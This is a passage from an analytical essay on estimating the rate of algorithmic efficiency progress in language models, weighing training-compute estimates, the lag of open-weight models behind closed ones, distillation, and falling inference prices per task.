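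A model effect of −1.3 is equivalent to wasting about 98% of the compute. Some of that could be real, since GPT-4.5 disappointed many people and Llama 2 70B was unusually efficient for Meta. But an inflated compute figure would produce the same result. Here is the calculation again with lower estimates from Epoch AI's work, leaving every coefficient unchanged:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Contribution of scale | Share of the 2.5 gain | Model effect |
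| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (used in the study) | 2.9 | 115% | −1.3 |
| 7.1 × 10²⁶ (high hardware case) | 2.3 | 92% | −0.7 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ (middle of the hardware range) | 2.0 | 78% | −0.4 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (from benchmark scores) | 1.5 | 59% | +0.1 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's published estimate, which nearly eliminates the negative model effect. This isn't independent support, because benchmark-based estimates are made by assuming ordinary efficiency. The hardware estimates are better evidence. Using them removes between two-fifths and two-thirds of the unexplained inefficiency, and scale remains the largest contributor.

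Correcting the compute of OpenAI's other models would also change OpenAI's developer effect. If every OpenAI figure were ten times too high, its factor would be 100× instead of 10× at a fixed slope. But the estimate for GPT-4o seems much more accurate. Alan Thompson lists it at 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. So the error may vary a lot from model to model.

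### The rerun without the guessed models

Because the LifeArchitect.AI figures were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 793 other models. They found similar patterns and concluded that scale remained the main source of progress at the frontier. This supports their results on the overall slope, shared progress and the efficiency of open developers, since the 16 doubtful entries evidently did not produce them. The repeat analysis cannot support the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, because it excludes the data they came from.

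The rerun's frontier result also depends on a compute figure that seems too high. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%, and the study lists its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP. The rule of six gives that figure if all 671 billion of the model's parameters are counted for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and counting only those gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times less.

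DeepSeek-V3's score is 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds. (The study's table gives 2.5, the same total as for GPT-4.5, but the parts it lists add up to 1.2.) With the published compute figure, scale contributes 1.5 of this gain. With compute recalculated from active parameters and the same slope, it contributes 0.5, a little over a quarter. DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so better methods and data must account for most of the rest. The error in the published compute figure is probably at least part of the reason DeepSeek ranks last in the developer table.

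One pair of models can't show how much scale matters in general, and a full correction would require redoing the calculation for every mixture-of-experts model in the sample. But without the closed models, the evidence that scale dominates at the frontier is weaker than the rerun suggests.

### Leads that change over time

Even with perfect compute figures, this regression couldn't show whether closed developers' lead is growing, because it estimates one effect per developer for the whole two and a half years. Suppose one developer is always 10 times as efficient as the baseline, while another's advantage grows fivefold each year, from 2 times to 50 times over two years. If their models are spread evenly over time, the regression gives both developers a factor of about 10.

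The growth would appear in the model effects, with early models below the developer's average and later ones above it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that changes in developer effects end up there and say they had too few models to estimate them separately. The evidence from GPT-4.5, a late OpenAI model, depends on the compute estimate. With the study's figure, its model effect is about −0.5, which makes it a quarter as efficient as OpenAI's average and hints at a shrinking lead. With the middle hardware estimate, the effect is about +0.5, which makes it four times as efficient as the average and hints at a growing lead.

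A single factor also hides any lead that grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that if algorithmic progress favours large scale, scaling-law estimates identify only the effect of compute on capability, not that of better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if newer methods worked better at scale, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

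The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the team had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. This is sensible for comparing training compute, but it removes the clearest case of a closed developer getting ahead with a new method. If reasoning techniques cut pre-training compute tenfold, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a developer that had them first could have had a tenfold lead that doesn't appear in the regression. When the team added the ten models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

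### Llama 3.1 405B as a yardstick

There is a simpler argument that closed developers had no large lead in mid-2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about as much compute as the leading closed models and came close to them in capability. Its methods were conservative, and it described them in detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard dense Transformer with a few small modifications, such as one that speeds up generation. If a closed developer had been 100 times as efficient, it could have matched Llama with 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and with its full compute budget it should have produced a far better model than any then on sale.

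Independent evidence about a closed model's compute can make this comparison more precise. Epoch AI cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that its training involved no larger or more expensive model. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $20 million to $60 million buys between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama were equally capable, Anthropic's methods were between 0.9 and 2.6 times as efficient as Meta's. The same calculation with Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o puts OpenAI's methods at between 0.8 and 3.8 times as efficient as Meta's. These figures fit the 2.2× gap between OpenAI and Meta in the full regression and make the 31× gap among larger models hard to believe.

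Treating the models as equally capable hides some of the closed developers' lead, however. At the study's slope, going from 70% to 75% on MMLU-Pro takes about twice the compute, and at the flatter slope for larger models, 3.5 times as much. A closed model that was only slightly better than Llama could therefore have been several times as efficient. Closed developers also had reason to train small models for longer than was optimal, because small models are cheaper to run, whereas Meta chose a size for its largest model that was approximately optimal for its training budget. Closed developers may therefore have used some of their training compute to lower running costs, which would make their methods look worse than they were.

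Llama doesn't reflect only public knowledge either, because Meta, like the closed developers, is a rich company with its own private data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more diverse data and to larger scale. Meta described how it prepared the data but did not release the dataset, so an academic group with the same compute might not have been able to reproduce the result.

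With those allowances, a lead over Meta of around 4× in mid-2024 is plausible, but a lead of 100× is not. This limits how much faster the closed frontier can have improved over the preceding years. If OpenAI had no lead when it published GPT-3's details in 2020 and a 4× lead four years later, its lead grew by about 1.4× per year. A public rate of 3× per year would then imply a rate of about 4.2× per year at OpenAI. But the bound covers only methods used in models released by mid-2024, so it leaves out techniques still in testing, including the reasoning methods that OpenAI released a few months later.

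## What the lag of open models reveals

Since Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight models have repeatedly matched the best closed ones, usually a few months later. Measuring the delay requires only test scores and release dates. To estimate a closed developer's efficiency from it, an analyst finds an open model with known compute that matches an earlier closed model, counts the time between the two releases, and allows for the closed developer's progress in the meantime.

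Let L be the lag in years and a the closed developer's annual efficiency factor. When the open model comes out, the closed developer could repeat its old model with 1/a^L of the original compute. Its lead in efficiency on that date is therefore

closed lead = a^L × (open model's compute / closed model's compute)

A lead below 1× means that the open developer is the more efficient one. Here is what a lag of four months implies:

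| Compute of the open model, relative to the closed model it matches | Closed lead if a = 3× | Closed lead if a = 10× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three times as much | 4.3× | 6.5× |
| The same | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| A tenth | 0.14× | 0.22× |

The same lag is consistent with a closed developer being six times as efficient as its open rivals or only a seventh as efficient. Determining which is true requires knowing how much compute the closed model used.

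A change in the lag can even point the wrong way. In the October 2025 comparison by Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a month earlier. In newer data from Epoch AI, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both closed models have compute estimates:

| | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 |
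| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Open match | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Lag | 33 days | 93 days |
| Closed lead if a = 3× | 1.6× | 0.16× |

After adjusting for compute, closed models' small lead in efficiency turns into a sixfold lead for open models, even though the lag nearly tripled. The exact figures are doubtful because the compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on its benchmark scores. But even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of the range Anthropic's comments allow, DeepSeek would be about twice as efficient. Part of the reversal comes from the change of open developer, from Meta, which used a conservative dense model, to DeepSeek, which used a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's compute figure may also leave out help from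 other companies' models.

### How long the lag is

The latest measurement of the lag on the ECI covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If the open model must score strictly higher than the model it catches up with, the lag rises to six months.

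For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 points. The later figure of four months is well within that interval, and it is an average over days, whereas the earlier one is an average over capability levels. So the ECI doesn't show a clear change between the two periods. Individual lags varied far more than the averages. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap, which reopened two months later when OpenAI released o1-mini.

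A different index gives a slightly more favourable picture of open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and counted the days since a closed model had first reached each open model's score:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
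| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

The Kimi models, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had shorter lags at release than R1. But the lag at release understates how far behind open models are over time, because a model's lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's daily average includes this added lag.

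An open model can also trail closed models by only a short time and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 did.

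General indices probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. The lag is longer on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, both from autumn 2026.

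Tuning to benchmarks may have inflated open models' scores more in early 2025 than it does now. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If that is right, open models have caught up somewhat in practical usefulness, even if their lag on benchmarks has stayed steady.

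### What a steady lag implies

Suppose that capability depends on effective compute in the same way for open and closed developers. If the lag is steady, both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. If the lag lengthens, closed developers' effective compute is growing faster. When open developers' effective compute grows by a factor of E per year and the lag lengthens by s years per year, closed developers' effective compute grows by a factor of E^(1/(1 − s)) per year.

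Take open developers whose compute grows fourfold a year and whose efficiency improves 3× per year, so that E is 12. The efficiency factor at the closed frontier then depends on the lag and on how fast closed developers' compute grows:

| Lag | Closed compute grows 2× per year | 4× per year | 8× per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinks by 3 months per year | 3.7× | 1.8× | 0.9× |
| Steady | 6× | 3× | 1.5× |
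| Grows by 3 months per year | 14× | 6.9× | 3.4× |

The evidence on the lag best fits the middle row, but which column applies is much less clear. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds that open models have fallen somewhat further behind in training compute while their lag in capability has stayed roughly constant. Taken literally, this means that open developers' efficiency has been improving faster than closed developers' efficiency.

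However, the answer depends on which closed models are compared. DeepSeek's training compute rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in April 2026, or about 2.2× per year. The largest training runs had been growing about 5× per year, so if the lag held steady, their developers' efficiency would have improved at less than half DeepSeek's rate. But the compute of the most capable closed models had grown by at most 1.6× per year in the two and a half years after GPT-4. At that pace, a steady lag would mean that closed developers' efficiency improved about 1.4 times as fast as DeepSeek's. These growth rates cover different periods, so neither result is an estimate, but a steady lag is compatible with closed developers improving their efficiency either faster or slower than DeepSeek.

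### DeepSeek and o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, which is the lag Raschka reports. The full o1, released in December 2024, was harder to match. It scores 142.8 on the ECI, slightly above even the May 2025 version of R1.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training. A tenfold saving in 130 days would be a rate of more than 600× per year, which is implausibly high.

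Ordinary progress in training methods may explain much of the tenfold difference. Most of the compute in both models went into pre-training, and the underlying models were released further apart than the reasoning models were. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1, came out seven and a half months later. Over that time, methods improving at 3× per year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2, and methods improving at 10× per year would cut it by a factor of 4.

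The rest depends on GPT-4o's compute, which outsiders estimate at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the low end, o1 used 2.5 times as much compute as R1, and seven and a half months of normal progress would roughly cover the difference. At the high end, that progress would leave a factor of three to six unexplained, which could reflect better methods at DeepSeek, training on other models' outputs, or scores that overstate R1's ability. In his earlier article for Epoch AI, Ho also finds R1 unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

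OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay longer than 130 days. But the announcement also showed competitors that the approach worked. Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks.

### Whether open developers can keep pace

In an April essay for Epoch AI, Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Many open developers are in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To catch up, open developers in this position need efficiency gains that their richer rivals don't share.

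Ho expects richer developers to innovate faster than poorer ones, if anything, because testing ideas takes compute and richer companies can pay more for researchers. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Limited resources do give poorer developers a reason to look for better methods, and a failed experiment on a small training run costs less than one on a large run.

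Copying can be quick. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, despite having few details about it. The team's version used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. But richer developers can copy too, especially from open models. And a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need, say, three months to train a model with it. That is close to the lag on the ECI, so part of the lag may simply be training time, from which we could infer little about anyone's efficiency.

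Training on a stronger model's outputs is the only route that clearly favours developers who are behind. Ho guesses that it reduces the compute open developers need several-fold, but not tenfold. He concludes that they probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though he calls his evidence limited. If he is right, any apparent efficiency advantage of open models over closed ones is suspect, because it most likely comes from training on the closed models' outputs.

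### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce all of its teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the finished text. Users of a closed model normally see only the text, but they can still train their own model on its answers to a large number of prompts. Most people now call this distillation too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. From the alleged number of exchanges, Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens.

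A student can learn from much less. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. For the version with 14 billion parameters, the rule of six gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.02% of what Alibaba had spent on pre-training it. These are the results:

| Model | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
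| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for such scores several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the estimates differ so much, a single benchmark can be misleading. Across a wider range of tasks, the saving is probably several-fold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the techniques that contributed to this result.

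Smaller students also score lower, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distillation doesn't remove the need for large-scale reinforcement learning either.

### The teacher's compute

By the usual accounting, the 14-billion-parameter student took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly all of it in Alibaba's pre-training. Adding the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into R1 brings the total to 5.6 × 10²⁴, or 3.5 times as much. Similarly, DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute, but someone who has to train both models needs 103%.

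When a developer copies an existing capability through distillation, the teacher model already exists, so the student's low training compute is valid evidence of catch-up progress. A developer at the frontier has no stronger teacher. If a rival uses distillation to match a leader's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the reduction in compute as frontier progress would overstate the leader's effective compute by a factor of ten.

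Distillation inflates the measured annual rate only while its benefit is growing. If distillation makes no difference at first but after two years cuts the compute open developers need by a factor of four, it accounts for a factor of two per year, and a measured rate of 6× includes only 3× from everything else. If the reduction then stays at a factor of four, it no longer biases later estimates of the rate, though open models still look four times as efficient as their developers' own methods would make them.

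Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a teacher model's compute or large amounts of synthetic data would obscure that relationship. Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI included distilled models because it measures catch-up, so its faster rates don't apply to the closed frontier.

But distillation may not explain much of the difference between the two studies. Putting the distilled models back lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if distillation were driving the result. The comparison is imperfect, because adding the models also changed the slope used in the calculation and the filter must have missed some distilled models. Still, Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that distillation accounts for most of the progress, partly because studies that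 exclude it find fast rates.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) takes the opposite view of where the gains come from, giving better data and distillation a large role. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, total less than 10×, or roughly 30% per year. It credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running models, but does not estimate its effect on training efficiency. The post is a quick analysis by a self-described non-expert, so it is weak evidence on the size of the effect.

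### Open-weight releases by closed developers

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, offer a partial view of a closed developer's methods, because outsiders have reasonably good estimates of their training compute. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, and differences between developers can't explain the gap because OpenAI trained both models.

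Epoch AI derives a rate of 2× to 5× per year from this comparison, a range that widens over time. Over 5.2 years, 2× per year compounds to a saving of about 36×, and 5× per year to more than 4,000×.

Using gpt-oss-20b to measure OpenAI's progress could give a rate that is too low or too high. OpenAI had an incentive to leave its best methods out of a model that competitors can inspect, and a small model can't show the benefit of methods that help only at large scale. Both would make the true rate higher than the estimate. But OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b on the outputs of larger models, which would make it look more efficient than it is. It also reasons before it answers, unlike the earlier OpenAI models in the comparison, so some of its gain on MMLU may come from the extra computation it uses to answer.

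The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, came out two days before GPT-5, so the two can be roughly compared. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 140.8 on the ECI, while GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 150.0. On the ECI's scale, the average slope that Ho and colleagues found for Meta's models is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute, so it should score about 10 points higher if the two models are equally efficient. The actual difference is 9.2 points, so by this calculation their efficiency is about the same. The slopes of the individual Llama families give results ranging from GPT-5 being twice as efficient to gpt-oss-120b being nearly twice as efficient.

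That would make gpt-oss-120b representative of OpenAI's efficiency in mid-2025. If OpenAI distilled it, however, the methods behind GPT-5 were better than the comparison suggests. Epoch AI also grades its compute figure for GPT-5 "Speculative", and any error in that figure changes the comparison by the same factor.

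## What falling prices reveal

OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's training compute, but it does publish the price per million tokens. Prices are available for closed models as well as open ones, and tracking them requires no guesses about chips or parameter counts. If the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls quickly, the models that reach it have probably become more efficient in some way. But prices also depend on hardware and profit margins, and they reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall even if the cost of training one does not change.

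### From price per token to cost per task

Developers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. A reasoning model's intermediate working counts as output. The cost of a task is therefore

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Price per token alone can be misleading because reasoning models differ widely in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks, which implies that it used about seven times as many tokens.

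Price per token can also understate savings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, at a total cost of $33.27. Three months later GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, scored 84.0% for $1.33. The total cost fell 25-fold, but Luna's price per token at launch was a fifth of GPT-5.5's, so the other factor of five must have come mainly from using fewer tokens.

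Coding agents add a further complication because they resend the whole conversation at every step, and developers charge less for text the model has already processed. These "cache reads" account for 96% to 99% of the token costs of such agents, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Anthropic charges the same input and output prices for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5 but 75% less for cache reads, a cut that a study of only input and output prices would miss.

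### A fall of 13× per year

In 2025, Epoch AI used prices per token to estimate that the price of a given level of performance was falling by 9× to 900× per year, depending on the level. Its newer study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson, instead measures the cost of completing a benchmark. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, comparing different models as well as different reasoning settings and token budgets for the same model.

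Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, something that cost $1 costs about 8 cents a year later, a fall of 13× per year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives 16× to 19× per year for mathematics and 7× to 10× for games. Costs fall at a rate of 75× per year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7× per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

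Their main example is the price of scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an OpenAI model they call o3 could do this for $0.30 per question. (The date they give is that of o3-mini, a smaller model.) Just under 18 months later, Luna could do it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall, or about 80× per year.

But OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July, after the model launched but before the study was published. At the original price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would buy fewer than 70 tokens, which is very little for a hard science question. At the reduced price of $1.20, it would buy about 330. The example therefore probably uses the reduced price. If so, a factor of five in the price fall came from OpenAI charging less for an existing model. Without the cut, the price would have fallen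 145-fold, or about 28× per year.

The 13× average also doesn't show the long pauses and sudden drops in cost. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026.

Price indices for the whole market fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% per year, or 1.7×, between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives more weight to widely used models and covers a longer period, estimates a fall of about 70% per year, or 3.3×. These indices track typical prices per token, whereas Roodman and Emberson track the cheapest way to get a result, so the rates need not agree. Zhu also could not establish that the cost per completed task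 had fallen, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and could not use them to test the figure of 13×.

Zhu's work points to a weakness in any study that holds a benchmark score fixed. A cheap new model that has partly memorised a test may match an older model's score without matching its ability. Six of the benchmarks behind the quality measure showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it reduced the annual fall in price from 2.4× to 1.5×.

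### Removing hardware gains and profit margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach also led the experiments on scale and algorithmic progress, but this study uses market data. The team multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, taking past prices from archived web pages. It then fitted

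log(cost) = constant + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where performance is the log-odds of a correct answer and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main analysis uses only models that offered the best score for their cost, or the lowest cost for their score, when they entered the data.

The team then divided the yearly fall by 1.43 to remove hardware gains, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing power drops 30% per year. It also looked at open-weight models alone to remove changes in profit margins. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.

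| Test | Models | Annual fall in cost (90% interval) | After removing hardware gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open only | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | All | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 8.2× |
| AIME | Open only | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | All | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | 3.3× |

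The two open-only rows are the source of the paper's estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of running models by about 3× per year. The estimate applies only to the best-value models. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by 1.2× per year, less than the assumed gain from hardware.

Keeping only open models brings back the original sample problem, because it leaves out closed frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that open models trail closed ones by a few months to a year, so the technical trend should be similar. But a steady delay doesn't show which group's efficiency is improving faster.

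Worse, the method would hide any faster progress at closed developers. On AIME, costs fell 11.7× per year across all models and 4.7× across open ones. The team attributes such gaps to shrinking profit margins at closed developers. If those developers had instead improved their algorithms faster, the gap would look the same, and the calculation would leave out that progress.

Some separate evidence suggests price competition. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA, the lowest price dropped suddenly, with no matching drop among open models. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a forum post, similarly suggests that cheap open models pushed down the prices of later closed models. Competition is a natural explanation for the sudden drop, but one unusually efficient closed model could also have caused it.

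### What a 13× fall could consist of

The fall in the cost of a task is the product of four factors:

fall in cost = hardware × margin × serving × model

Four factors can change the price of reaching a given score: cheaper computing power, a change in profit margins, better software for running the same model, and changes to the model itself. A new model may have fewer active parameters or need fewer tokens to reach the same score. Better training methods affect the price mainly through these changes to the model.

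The gross margin, m, is the share of the price left after paying for the computation, so the price equals the cost divided by 1 − m. If the margin falls from 80% to 50%, the price falls by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, even if the cost stays the same.

Suppose this happened during a year in which the price of a task fell 13×. Dividing by 1.43 for hardware leaves 9.1×, and dividing by 2.5 for the margin leaves 3.6×. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, an OpenAI forum post, reports that improvements to the low-level code that runs on the chips reduced serving costs by 20%, and that better drafting of tokens by a small model raised efficiency by more than 15%. If these two gains multiply, serving accounts for about 1.44×, which leaves 2.5× for changes to the model.

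Both the margin and the hardware figure are open to doubt. Developers don't publish the margins on individual models. Hardware gains may exceed 1.43× because the speed of a running model depends on memory as well as on operations per second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6×. These are totals, not costs. But if performance per dollar outpaced raw computing power by the same ratio of 1.8, the hardware factor would be about 2.5×. Here is what remains of the 13× for changes to the model under different assumptions, with serving gains fixed at 1.44×:

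| Change in gross margin over the year | Remainder if hardware improves 1.43× | Remainder if hardware improves 2.5× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises from 50% to 70% | 10.5× | 6.0× |
| No change | 6.3× | 3.6× |
| Falls from 80% to 50% | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Falls from 90% to 50% | 1.3× | 0.7× |

The same fall in prices could therefore mean that models became ten times as efficient to run in a year, or slightly less efficient.

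Large changes in margin are plausible. Luna's price fell by a factor of five about three weeks after launch. OpenAI's disclosed serving gains explain only 1.44× of this, and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the next model up, fell by 20% on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart without the cut. Most of the cut was probably a reduction in margin. Some of it could reflect savings that OpenAI had made before launch but not yet passed on, since OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes improvements to every major layer of its systems.

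Margins can't keep falling forever, so they matter less over longer periods. A fall from 90% to 50% over three years explains only a 1.7× drop in price per year. However, each new level of performance may start with its own premium, so an average across many levels can include falling margins every year. Levels that models reached two years ago should be less affected. Their costs fall 4.7× per year, or 3.3× after removing hardware gains of 1.43×, which is almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open models. This is mildly reassuring, because Roodman and Emberson's data include closed models.

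### The best case for using prices

Researchers can use prices to compare two closed models from the same developer without estimating either model's compute or using open models as proxies. The comparison can also give a lower bound on the efficiency gain, because a margin cannot exceed 100% and a company can't sell below cost indefinitely.

The price of the same level of performance fell 725-fold between OpenAI's early 2025 model and Luna. If OpenAI had a 90% margin on the first model and sold Luna at cost, the change in margin explains a factor of ten. The remaining 72-fold fall, over a year and a half, is about 17× per year, or 12× after removing hardware gains of 1.43× per year. On these assumptions, OpenAI still became far more efficient at delivering this level of performance. This estimate would be lower if OpenAI sold Luna at a loss, and Roodman and Bye presumably chose the example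 because it was striking.

The same reasoning gives a smaller bound for a typical level of performance. A price fall of 13× per year compounds to 169× over two years. If margins fell from 90% to zero in that time, the cost of the computation still fell 17×, or 4.1× per year. Removing hardware gains leaves 2.9× per year with the lower hardware figure and 1.6× with the higher one.

Developers sometimes confirm that a lower price reflects a lower cost. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, at $4 per million input tokens instead of $5, it said the model needed less compute to serve than Opus 5. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which was then less than four weeks old. Woolf found the two OpenAI models comparable in performance. Studies of training compute can't yet cover any of these models.

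### Running a model and training one

Even a perfect measure of running costs would not give the annual efficiency factor, which concerns training compute. Suppose a developer halves a model's active parameters and doubles its training tokens. By the rule of six, training takes as much compute as before, but generating each token takes half as much. If the smaller model is as capable as the larger one, running efficiency has doubled and training efficiency hasn't changed. Better serving software also lowers running costs without affecting training, and distillation can produce a model that is cheap to run but depends on an expensive teacher.

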